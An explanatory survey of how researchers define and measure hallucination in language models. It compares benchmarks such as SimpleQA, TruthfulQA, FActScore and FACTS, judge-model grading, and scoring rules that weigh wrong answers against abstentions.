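# Reliability of language models on factual, unanswerable, medical, long-document and citation tasks

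## What counts as a reliable answer

A language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next, which it learns to do from a very large body of text called its training data. People ask these models about history, law, medicine and their own documents, and the models sometimes reply with fluent statements that are wrong or unsupported. Researchers call these statements hallucinations, though they disagree about what the word should cover.

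Researchers measure how often a model fails with a benchmark, which is a set of tasks and a rule for scoring the answers that they can apply to many models under the same conditions. Separate benchmarks test recalling facts, declining questions that have no answer, giving medical answers, staying faithful to long documents and citing sources correctly. These benchmarks use different standards for what is right, so a score means little to a reader who does not know which standard was used.

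### One answer, four standards

Suppose a nurse asks a model for the daily dose of Tarvolin, an invented drug, and pastes in a leaflet from the ward. The model replies that the usual dose is 20 mg a day and cites a national guideline.

Suppose also that the drug's current official label gives the usual adult dose as 20 mg a day, or 5 mg for adults with kidney disease. The ward's leaflet, printed before the label changed, gives 10 mg. The guideline exists but covers only when to start the drug and contains no dose. The nurse has not said whether the patient has kidney disease.

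| Standard | What the grader looks at | Verdict on "20 mg a day" |
|---|---|---|
| The facts of the world | The current label | Correct |
| The supplied document | The ward leaflet | Wrong: the leaflet gives 10 mg |
| The cited source | The national guideline | Unsupported: the guideline contains no dose |
| The detail in the question | Whether one definite answer is possible | Premature: the dose depends on the patient's kidneys |

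None of these graders has made a mistake. If the model had answered "10 mg", it would have passed the check against the leaflet and failed the check against the label. Which check matters depends on how the answer will be used. A pharmacist collecting old leaflets for correction needs to know what this one says. A nurse about to give the drug needs the current dose for this patient, so it would have been more useful for the model to ask about kidney disease first than to answer with any number.

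A statement is factual if it agrees with the facts as established sources record them. It is grounded if the document or source on which the answer should rest supports it. "20 mg a day" is factual but not grounded in either the leaflet or the guideline. A model abstains when it gives no definite answer because it does not know or because the question has no answer. Declining for safety reasons does not count as abstention.

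### The dispute over "hallucination"

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed over time. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any part of a summary that the original document did not support, even if that part was true. Once models began to answer questions without a source document, many researchers used the word for fluent content that was factually wrong.

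Researchers who use these different meanings can disagree about the same sentence. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a model is given a passage that lists Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who studies general factual questions might not, because it is true.

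A stricter definition comes from Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They call an output a hallucination if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the context that the user supplied. Factuality, for them, is a separate matter, because judging it requires an authority outside the model. Their taxonomy has two categories:

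- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied context or has no support in it. If a document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, and a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true and is still an intrinsic hallucination.
- An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, and the supplied context can neither confirm nor refute it. A model that describes the book collection of Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookshop that does not exist, produces an extrinsic hallucination.

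Some false answers fall outside both categories. A model whose training data end in September 2023 may name Tokyo as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. That answer has been wrong since the Paris Games of 2024, but it matches the training data, so Bang and colleagues treat it as a failure of factuality only. They also exclude controversial statements that have some support in the training data.

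The argument for separating hallucination from factuality is practical. Training a model to decline when uncertain reduces hallucination but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying up-to-date documents can improve factuality. This is a good reason for developers to keep the two apart. The distinction is less helpful to users, because a nurse who receives an outdated dose from old training text runs the same risk whether the error is called a hallucination or a factual error.

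Measurement is also a problem because outsiders usually cannot inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues work around this by writing their questions from Wikipedia, which they assume most advanced models have trained on. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) broadly agree that a hallucination is a statement without grounding, but they find this test weak for long answers. A model may have learned something from another source, so a conflict with a Wikipedia article does not prove a conflict with the training data. They instead require models to cite sources, and they count an answer as a hallucination if it has either a reference failure, where the source does not exist or its details are wrong, or a content-grounding failure, where the source exists but does not support the claim.

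This gives graders something they can open and read, but it changes the question. A supporting source shows that the claim has a basis, not that the model learned the claim there. Researchers still use the training-data definition too, and it works best when they know what data they have added. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), a study of how a privacy technique affects the learning of new facts, applies this definition. It does not count a correct claim as a hallucination if the claim appears anywhere in the training data, even if the article being evaluated lacks it.

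Other papers often use "hallucination" to mean little more than a wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, compares answers with facts from authoritative publications and explicitly does not use the training-data standard. *PRISM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word even more broadly. It converts each model's performance to a score out of 100 and defines the hallucination rate as 100 minus that score. Its tasks include mathematical reasoning and instructions about length, format and language, so a true answer that exceeds a word limit can raise the rate. Fan and colleagues exclude such errors, and give "1+1=3" as an example of faulty reasoning that is not a hallucination.

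Liu and colleagues propose that every benchmark should specify which reference determines what is true, which part of it the model can access, and how to settle conflicts between sources. In the Tarvolin case, a benchmark designer would have to say whether the label or the leaflet is the reference, whether the model can access either, and which one prevails when they conflict. Each claim can then be classified as true, false or unknown, and only false claims count as hallucinations.

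The proposal makes the choices explicit but leaves them to its users, and Liu and colleagues concede that the conflict rule may be subjective. Not everyone treats unknown claims as they do. The short-answer test of Bang and colleagues counts an unverifiable answer as a hallucination because every question in the test has an answer. A workable general definition of a hallucination is a plausible statement that the relevant standard does not support, provided the writer always specifies whether that standard is the world, a supplied document or a cited source.

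### Answering from memory, with search or from a document

The conditions of a test matter as much as its definitions. In a closed-book test, the model must answer from its training alone, without a search tool or a supplied document. Other tests let the model search the web, or give it a document and require it to answer from that.

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 1,000 short factual questions intended for closed-book use only. When models could use tools, their performance was nearly perfect, but the questions no longer measured what the models could recall.

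The nurse's question would work the same way. In a closed-book test, the model can give only the dose it learned in training, which may be out of date. With search, it might find the new label or an old page that still gives 10 mg. If the task is to report the dose in the leaflet, the grounded answer is 10 mg, and a careful model might add that the current label differs.

### The four grades

On benchmarks of short factual questions, a grader usually sorts each answer into one of a few categories. Jackson and colleagues use four, and illustrate them with a question about the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8.

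| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Contains the reference answer or its equivalent | "24.8" |
| Partly correct | Accurate and nearly complete, but at the wrong level of detail | "25" |
| Wrong | Contradicts the reference answer or differs from it in meaning | "28.0" |
| Not attempted | Gives no answer, for example because the model states that it does not know | A reply that the model is not certain of the value without checking a source |

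Bang and colleagues object to recording only whether the right answer appeared, because this puts an abstention and an invented answer in the same category, although they have different implications for hallucination. A nurse who asks about a dose will check the label if the model answers "I don't know", but may not if it confidently gives a wrong dose. These benchmarks calculate all their reported rates from counts of the grades.

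### How a judge model grades a short answer

AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions, and people cannot read every answer each time a company releases a model. Researchers therefore use a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. SimpleQA, which Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced at OpenAI, shows the usual procedure:

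1. The researchers prepare questions with reference answers. For SimpleQA, two people answered each question independently, and the researchers kept it only if the answers matched.
2. The model under test answers the question without seeing the reference answer.
3. The judge model receives the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, together with instructions that define each grade and give examples.
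4. The judge model returns a single letter for correct, incorrect or not attempted (SimpleQA has no grade for partly correct answers), and the researchers count the letters.

The judge only has to compare two short texts, the model's answer and the reference answer. This is much easier than knowing who won an award in 2010, but if the reference answer is wrong, the grade can be wrong too.

In Bang and colleagues' evaluation, a judge first decides whether the model abstained. If the model answered, the judge classifies the answer as correct, incorrect or unverifiable.

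The method works well for plain answers. In an informal check, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded answers, 100 for each grade, and disagreed with the judge on two. Bang and colleagues report that their judge was 96.67% accurate in deciding whether a model had abstained and 95.56% accurate in deciding whether an answer was correct.

Borderline answers are harder to grade because the grade depends on the instructions as well as the judge. For the question of how many UN Volunteers served in 2019, the reference answer is 8,282. Under the original SimpleQA instructions, which require a match to the last significant figure, 8,333 was graded incorrect. Haas and colleagues accept anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so under their instructions 8,333 is correct. They also changed the rule for hedging. If a model lists several possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's daughters without choosing one, the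 answer counts as incorrect under the original instructions and as not attempted under the revised ones.

Other papers use different grading instructions. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving information from a model's context into its stored memory, grades SimpleQA answers with a much shorter prompt that counts incomplete answers as incorrect. Jackson and colleagues grade nearly complete answers separately, but their instructions are not wholly consistent. They count "100.2 million" as correct against a reference of "100 million", but "28.1 million" as only partly correct against a reference of 28. Two published scores on the same questions may therefore reflect different grading rules, and readers should check the judge's instructions before comparing them.

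### Checking a long answer claim by claim

An answer of several paragraphs may contain twenty true statements and two false ones, so researchers split such answers into separate claims and check each one instead of giving the whole answer a single grade.

In the long-answer test of Bang and colleagues, a language model first splits the answer into separate claims. In their example, the model extracts three claims from a sentence about the flag of the Empress of Japan: the flag has a chrysanthemum design, its background is white, and its shape is square. The sentence also described the design as smaller than another one, but the model did not extract that detail, so no later step could detect an error in it.

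The system then finds Wikipedia pages whose titles match names in the question, cuts them into short passages, and selects the passages closest to the claim. A judge model decides whether these passages support the claim. The answer's precision is the share of its claims that are supported. A model could keep its precision high by writing very little, so Bang and colleagues also count the supported claims in the answer and compare that count with a target of 32.

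Many researchers use a system named SAFE to search the wider web instead. As Fan and colleagues describe it, SAFE writes a search query for each claim, collects short extracts from Google results, repeats this for five steps, and then decides whether the results support the claim. This works for facts that any encyclopedia contains, but it is less dependable when the evidence is in a table or footnote that the extract leaves out. SAFE may then reject a true claim, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous.

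The judge that Fan and colleagues built extracts each claim and its citation, then searches for up to five rounds, stopping when the evidence is sufficient. It can open the full text of sources, including PDFs, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words. It then separately checks whether the reference is real and its details are correct, and whether the source supports the claim. In one of their examples, the claim that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" has an accurate citation but fails on content, because the paper requires reference answers that do not change over time.

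To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers to research questions. They agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. The new judge matched their consensus labels on this question for 87.9% of claims, compared with 81.8% for SAFE. It matched the students on 97.0% of claims for the simpler question of whether the reference was real and correct. Ten answers from one field are a small sample, and the figures may not carry over to legal or medical sources.

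## Answering factual questions from memory

Researchers test how much a model remembers by asking it closed-book questions that each call for a single fact, such as a date or a name. They check the answers against real-world facts. A high score means that the model has stored many facts of the kind tested. How far the result applies to other facts depends on how the researchers chose the questions, and in most of these tests they deliberately chose ones that models tended to get wrong.

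### Common misconceptions

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested whether models repeat common misconceptions. They wrote 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. When they asked whether coughing can stop a heart attack, GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, replied that it can help.

A model learns to predict what people write, so it may learn to repeat falsehoods that people often write. Lin and colleagues call these errors imitative falsehoods. When they asked the largest GPT-3 model what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you will have seven years of bad luck. They expected larger models to produce more of these falsehoods because larger models predict their training text more accurately. In one family of models, the largest was 17% less truthful than a model one-sixtieth its size.

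The choice of questions might explain part of this result by making the largest GPT-3 model look worse than it is. The researchers tried their first draft questions on that model and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them. However, the phrasing alone is unlikely to be the cause, because larger models did better than smaller ones on questions that had the same wording pattern but did not involve misconceptions.

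An answer counts as truthful in this test if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would score 100%. The researchers therefore also judged whether each answer was informative. The best version of GPT-3 gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. The corresponding figures for a person with internet access were 94% and 87%.

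By 2025, Haas and colleagues considered TruthfulQA saturated, meaning that current models score so well on it that the results no longer separate them. Researchers still use its method. In *HalluScore*, Alansari and Luqman (2026) built an Arabic test of 827 questions, some translated from TruthfulQA. Like the TruthfulQA team, they tried questions on several models and kept those most likely to produce false answers.

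### SimpleQA and its corrected version

TruthfulQA covers widespread false beliefs, while OpenAI's SimpleQA, from 2024, covers facts that few people would know, such as which television station first aired a Canadian reality series in the United States. Each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions has one short answer that should not change over time. For example, the question writers had to ask in "which city" Barack and Michelle Obama met, because the name of the law firm where they met would also answer "where".

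The questions also had to be difficult. For each question, the writer looked at four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one answer was wrong. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the finished set correctly, and o1-preview answered 42.7%.

Questions chosen in this way might be hard only for OpenAI's models, so Wei and colleagues also tested models from Anthropic. The best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered 28.9% correctly. This low score is weaker evidence of difficulty than it looks, because Claude declined 35% of the questions. Of those it tried, it answered 44.5% correctly, compared with about 38% for GPT-4o.

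Some of the reference answers are wrong too. A third person answered a random sample of 1,000 questions, and the researchers checked every answer that didn't match the reference. They found real faults in 2.8% of the sample and estimated an error rate of around 3% for the whole benchmark. One faulty question asked when an exhibition had shown John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, but the car had appeared there in two different years.

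Haas and colleagues, at Google, found further problems. The set contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of all answers were dates. They reduced the set to 1,000 questions, called it SimpleQA Verified, and measured one model's performance after each step of the reduction. They used the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy. The harmonic mean of two numbers is twice their product divided by their sum, and is closer to the lower one.

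| Step | Questions left | F1 score of Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Start with the original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Correct or remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 | 56.5 |
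| Accept a range of values for numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Keep the 1,000 hardest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The final score is close to the original because two changes to the test largely offset each other. The model's knowledge didn't change, but correcting the answers and the grading of numbers raised its score from 54.0 to 58.4. The researchers then removed 73 questions that three leading models had all answered correctly, which lowered the score to 55.6.

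Selection can also affect some models more than others. The questions were filtered using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model used to select hard questions will tend to do badly on them, because its own mistakes helped determine which questions were included. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new set than on the old one, and Claude Sonnet 4, a successor to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 4.4 points lower.

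In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, at 55.3%, and GPT-5 reached 50.9%. In December, Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reported 72.1% for the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

### How FACTS Parametric chooses its questions

The writers of SimpleQA decided for themselves which facts to ask about, and nobody may ever have wanted to know many of them. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, started from questions in which many users had shown an interest. Their closed-book test, FACTS Parametric, is one of four in a larger suite. "Parametric" refers to a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and in which the model stores what it has learned. The researchers built the test in four steps:

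1. They collected questions that reflected widespread interest and chose the least common topics among them, since popular topics tend to be easy. A language model then filtered out questions without a single, short and stable answer.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a search tool, drafted an answer to each question. The researchers kept the question only if a Wikipedia page in the search results supported the draft.
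3. Five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, tried the questions without search. The researchers kept only those that all five got wrong.
4. Three people checked each remaining question. They judged whether the answer was correct, whether the question met the rules, and whether a Wikipedia page confirmed the answer. They could correct small faults, which another person then reviewed, and discarded the questions that they could not repair.

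This left 2,104 questions, some of which read like search queries. One is "kevin abstract hometown", and the answer is Corpus Christi, Texas. The researchers published half the questions and kept the other half private so that developers could not tailor their models to all of them.

The Wikipedia rule makes wrong answers easier to interpret. If a model gets a fact wrong that appeared only on an obscure web page, the fact may not have been in its training data. Most developers probably train their models on Wikipedia, so a wrong answer on this test more likely means that the fact was in the training data and the model failed to recall it.

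These are some of the results from December 2025. The last column gives the share of questions on which the model abstained.

| Model | Accuracy | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 1.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4 | 58.5% | 7.9% |
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 11.3% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2% | 29.9% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% |
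| o4-mini | 20.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% |

Companies have released newer models since then, so the table does not show which model leads now. The margins of error are about two percentage points either way, so the order of Grok 4, o3 and GPT-5 is uncertain. GPT-5.1 scored lower than GPT-5 by much more than that margin. Low accuracy can have different causes. GPT-5 mini declined to answer two-thirds of the questions, while o4-mini attempted most of them and was usually wrong.

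Google's model drafted the answers and also grades every model on the test, including Google's. Cheng and colleagues compared its grades with those of a panel that included models from OpenAI and xAI, and the ranking stayed the same. This suggests that the grading doesn't favor Google's models, but they could still have an advantage from the second step, which kept only questions for which Gemini had found an answer supported by Wikipedia.

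### Hard questions and everyday error

GPT-5 answered 55.7% of these questions correctly. This is not an estimate of its accuracy on ordinary factual questions, because the third step removed every question that any of the five open-weight models could answer, and those likely include most of the easy ones.

Suppose a model answers 960 of 1,000 everyday questions correctly, an accuracy of 96%. Five other models try the same questions, and there are 50 that all five get wrong. The first model answers 25 of those 50 correctly, so its accuracy on a benchmark made up of only those questions is 50%.

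Calculating the 4% from the 50% requires knowing how many questions the filter removed and how the model performed on them. The benchmark's scores measure performance on hard questions. They are still useful for comparing models, because questions that every model could answer would reveal no differences.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the model, describes a test of factual errors in everyday use. The company took prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations, let the models search the web, and used a judge model to look for factual errors. The share of claims with an error was 65% smaller for gpt-5-thinking, which reasons at length before it answers, than for the earlier model o3. The test is closer to ordinary use than trivia questions are, but outsiders cannot rerun it because the conversations are private. Human checkers also agreed with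 the judge on only 75% of claims, though OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the judge tended to catch more errors than the people did.

### PersonQA and the headlines about o3

OpenAI also has an internal test of recall, PersonQA, which consists of questions about people and publicly available facts about them. It drew wide attention when OpenAI (2025) released the system card for two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on April 16, 2025. The card gave these figures, with the older model o1 for comparison:

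| Test and measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

The hallucination rate doubled from o1 to o3, although people had generally expected newer models to be more reliable. The technology site TechCrunch reported the increase first, and others followed with articles such as Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) found the increase interesting but doubted that it deserved dozens of headlines. He added that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had published no further details of the test.

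The headlines left out that accuracy had also risen. OpenAI explained that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more correct claims and more false ones. It attributed o4-mini's poor result to its size, since smaller models store less knowledge, and called for more research into the causes.

The card does not define the denominator of its hallucination rate, but if both figures are shares of all questions, o1 gave no definite answer to about 37% of the PersonQA questions and o3 to about 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, with 12 more correct and 17 more wrong. Accuracy on attempted questions was about 75% for o1 and 64% for o3. OpenAI's explanation is therefore correct but incomplete, because the additional answers were wrong more often than right.

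Four months later, the hallucination section of the *GPT-5 System Card* reported SimpleQA scores but no PersonQA result, so it does not show whether the increase continued. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking had an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 40%, compared with 54% and 46% for o3. The hallucination rate fell much further between the smaller models, from 75% for o4-mini to 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, because the newer model declined many more questions. Its accuracy was slightly lower, at 22% compared with 24%. OpenAI's later *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* also uses SimpleQA to measure hallucination.

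On SimpleQA, o3 scored 49% in the April card and 54% in the August card. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures come from the latest versions of its models and may differ from those published at launch. Comparisons between two models are therefore more reliable when both figures come from the same card.

### From single facts to long answers

People often want an explanation or a biography, and a model that answers a short question correctly may get the same fact wrong in a longer text. When they introduced SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues left open whether accuracy on short answers carries over to longer ones. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* by asking 16 models for the same facts separately and as part of a complex request, with 600 queries in all. A model might give Einstein's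 date of birth correctly when asked only for that, but get it wrong in an account of his life. Accuracy also depended on a fact's position in the answer, and correct or incorrect statements tended to come in runs.

Short-answer scores therefore may not predict accuracy in long answers, so long answers need their own tests. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual approach in *FActScore*. They asked models to write biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Human annotators split each biography into single claims, or atomic facts, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. Whole sentences would have been too coarse to check, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

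A biography's score is its precision, the share of its facts that are supported, and a model's FActScore is its average score over the biographies it agreed to write. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, scored 42.5%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Facts that came later in a biography were less likely to be supported. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because people write more often about the basic details that usually come first, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones.

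Checking each biography by hand cost about four dollars, so the researchers built an automated checker and used it on 6,500 biographies from 13 more models. Its estimates came within two percentage points of the human scores.

Min and colleagues acknowledge that their method has limits. It gives all facts equal weight, so a wrong birthplace counts as much as a false criminal conviction. It checks facts against Wikipedia, so a true statement that Wikipedia omits may count as an error. Because the score measures precision, a model can raise it by writing little. A model can also raise its score by refusing to write about people it knows less well, since the average excludes refusals.

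LongFact, a set of questions from 2024 that ask for detailed answers about particular people, places or concepts, comes with a measure that addresses the problem of length. Its automatic checker is SAFE, the system that relies on extracts from Google results. The measure, F1@K, combines precision with the number of supported facts. K is the number of facts that a good answer should contain, which the researchers choose in advance:

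recall at K = supported facts ÷ K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall at K ÷ (precision + recall at K)

The test of long answers by Bang and colleagues has a target of 32 facts, which corresponds to a K of 32.

For example, suppose a student asks two models for a biography of a composer. One writes two sentences with 5 facts, all supported. The other writes a full page with 40 facts, of which 36 are supported and 4 are false.

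| Answer | Facts | Supported | Precision | F1@32 | F1@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sentences | 5 | 5 | 100% | 27% | 14% |
| Full page | 40 | 36 | 90% | 95% | 69% |

The two-sentence answer scores higher on precision alone, although the student could hardly write an essay from it. With K at 32, the longer answer has more than enough supported facts for full recall and scores much higher than the short one. With K at 64, the longer answer's score drops to 69%, even though the answer is the same.

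K should depend on how much the reader wants to know, and no single value suits every question. A reader copying the biography into a concert programme without checking it might reasonably prefer five facts that are all true. The formula also counts all facts equally, so 32 trivial details would score as well as 32 important ones.

### When the scores approach the limit

Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, so it missed roughly 210 of the 4,326 questions. If about 3% of the reference answers are faulty, around 130 questions are affected, and some of the answers marked wrong may be right. With so few questions left, a further gain of one or two points might reflect luck or agreement with faulty reference answers.

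The result applies only to models that can search the web. Without web access, gpt-5-thinking answered 55% of the same questions correctly, so SimpleQA was still hard enough to test GPT-5's memory.

Models appear to be close to a perfect score on LongFact, even without search. Fan and colleagues give an error rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 models, and OpenAI's charts give the underlying figures. Without search, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 1.1% of its claims about concepts and 1.4% of its claims about particular people, places and other objects (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*). With search, the figures fell to 0.7% and 0.8% (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*).

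Because these percentages are shares of claims, they correspond to precision, not F1@K, and do not measure how much the model wrote. OpenAI also checked the claims using o3 with a browsing tool instead of SAFE, so its results are not directly comparable with LongFact scores that rely on SAFE.

A model without web access gets 40% of SimpleQA questions wrong, but only about 1% of its claims on LongFact. The main reason is probably that SimpleQA asks for particular details that researchers chose because models often get them wrong, whereas in a long answer the model decides what to include. It can write a full page about a famous city without mentioning anything it is unsure of. LongFact's topics also tend to be ones about which a great deal has been written.

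An error rate of 1% is good evidence that a model can write accurately about well-known subjects, but poor evidence of its accuracy on obscure ones. In the same test without browsing, gpt-5-thinking made errors in 3.7% of its claims when it wrote biographies for FActScore prompts. For o3, the error rate was 24.2% on these biographies and 5.9% on concepts. The difference was larger in the original experiment by Min and colleagues, where ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. ChatGPT is a much older model, so these percentages don't measure the accuracy of current systems, but the pattern is a reason to test obscure subjects separately.

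Search does not necessarily solve this. PerplexityAI could look people up, but its score also fell by half between the best-known and the most obscure. The near-perfect results on SimpleQA may overstate how much search helps, because its questions are easier to look up than to remember. The question writers had to find each answer on at least two websites, one of which was Wikipedia for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions. A user asking about a little-known court case or a detail in the middle of a technical report may find no page that gives the answer. To keep their own test difficult for models with search, Fan and colleagues based half of its research questions on papers with only 5 to 30 citations.

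## Scoring wrong answers against "I don't know"

Accuracy gives zero credit for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so it cannot distinguish a model that invents an answer from one that answers "I don't know". Other measures can, using only four grades: correct, partly correct, wrong and not attempted. Which of two models looks more reliable often depends on the measure.

### Five measures from four counts

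Let c, p and i be the numbers of correct, partly correct and wrong answers, and a the number of questions the model declined. Suppose two models each take a 100-question test. Model A gets 50 right, 5 partly right and 40 wrong, and declines 5. Model B gets 45 right, 5 partly right and 10 wrong, and declines 40.

| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c ÷ (c + p + i + a) | 50% | 45% |
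| Attempted accuracy | c ÷ (c + p + i) | 53% | 75% |
| Error rate | i ÷ (c + p + i + a) | 40% | 10% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | i ÷ (p + i + a) | 80% | 18% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a) | 10 | 35 |

Model A wins on accuracy and loses on everything else. Its five extra correct answers came with thirty extra wrong ones.

Jackson and colleagues devised this version of the hallucination rate for AA-Omniscience. It leaves correct answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give the right one. Model A's 80% is therefore a share of the questions it failed to get right, not of all its answers. OpenAI's figures for gpt-5-thinking on SimpleQA without web access, 55% accuracy and 40% hallucination, appear to be shares of all questions. Under the AA-Omniscience formula, the same answers would give a hallucination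 rate of about 89%, because the model gave a wrong answer to 40 of every 45 questions it failed to get right.

A model can get a hallucination rate of 0% by declining every question, and an attempted accuracy of 100% by answering one question correctly and declining the rest. Neither figure is very informative without the model's accuracy across all questions.

OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 show the same reversal on FACTS Parametric, the closed-book test of questions of wide public interest. Cheng and colleagues report an accuracy of 57.0% for o3 and 55.7% for GPT-5. However, GPT-5 declined 13.3% of the questions and o3 only 1.9%, so GPT-5 had the higher attempted accuracy, at 64.3% compared with 58.2%. Subtracting the correct and declined answers leaves about 41% wrong for o3 and 31% for GPT-5. For every 1,000 questions, o3 gave 13 more correct answers, which is within the margin of error, and about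 100 more wrong ones, which is far outside it.

The F1 score, which combines the two accuracies, is 59.7 for GPT-5 and 57.6 for o3. F1 discourages guessing only mildly. It equals twice the number of correct answers divided by the total number of questions plus the number attempted. One more attempt therefore raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. For a model with an F1 of 58, a guess with a 30% chance of being right still raises the expected score.

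### When a guess pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L points. If a model's chance of being right is q, its expected score from answering is

q − (1 − q) × L

Answering has a higher expected score than declining, which scores zero, when q, the model's chance of being right, is greater than L ÷ (1 + L), where L is the number of points a wrong answer loses. If L is 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% when L is 3 and to 90% when L is 9. When L is 0, any guess with some chance of being right is better than declining.

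Accuracy sets L, the penalty for a wrong answer, to 0. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday at random has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so guessing slightly raises its expected accuracy. The net score sets L to 1, so the same guess loses almost a full point on average.

L depends on the user's situation. A pub quiz team loses nothing by guessing, so its L is 0. For a pharmacist who will act on a dose without checking it, one wrong answer might outweigh nine or more correct ones.

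### Why training produces guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because of how developers train and test them. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI when they wrote the paper. The team asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told the model to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

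Their argument begins with pretraining, when a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a very large body of text. They set out to prove that the model will produce errors even if that text contains none.

The proof compares writing statements with judging them. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements from the training text and half of random errors, in which the task is to tell them apart. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a certain threshold, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that a model that does badly at this must also make errors when it writes:

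error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (valid replies ÷ erroneous replies) − δ

The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that falls above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. A question about a birthday has two valid replies (the right date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term, the ratio of valid to wrong replies, is about 0.5%. If a model misjudged 15% of statements about birthdays and δ were 1%, at least 28% of what it wrote about birthdays would be wrong.

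Models judge some kinds of fact worse than others. Spelling follows patterns, so a model can learn to recognise a misspelling it has never seen. Birthdays follow no pattern, and while Einstein's appears many times in the training text, another person's may appear only once, in an obituary, or not at all. For such arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating what a sample has missed. When many items have turned up only once, many others have probably not turned up yet.

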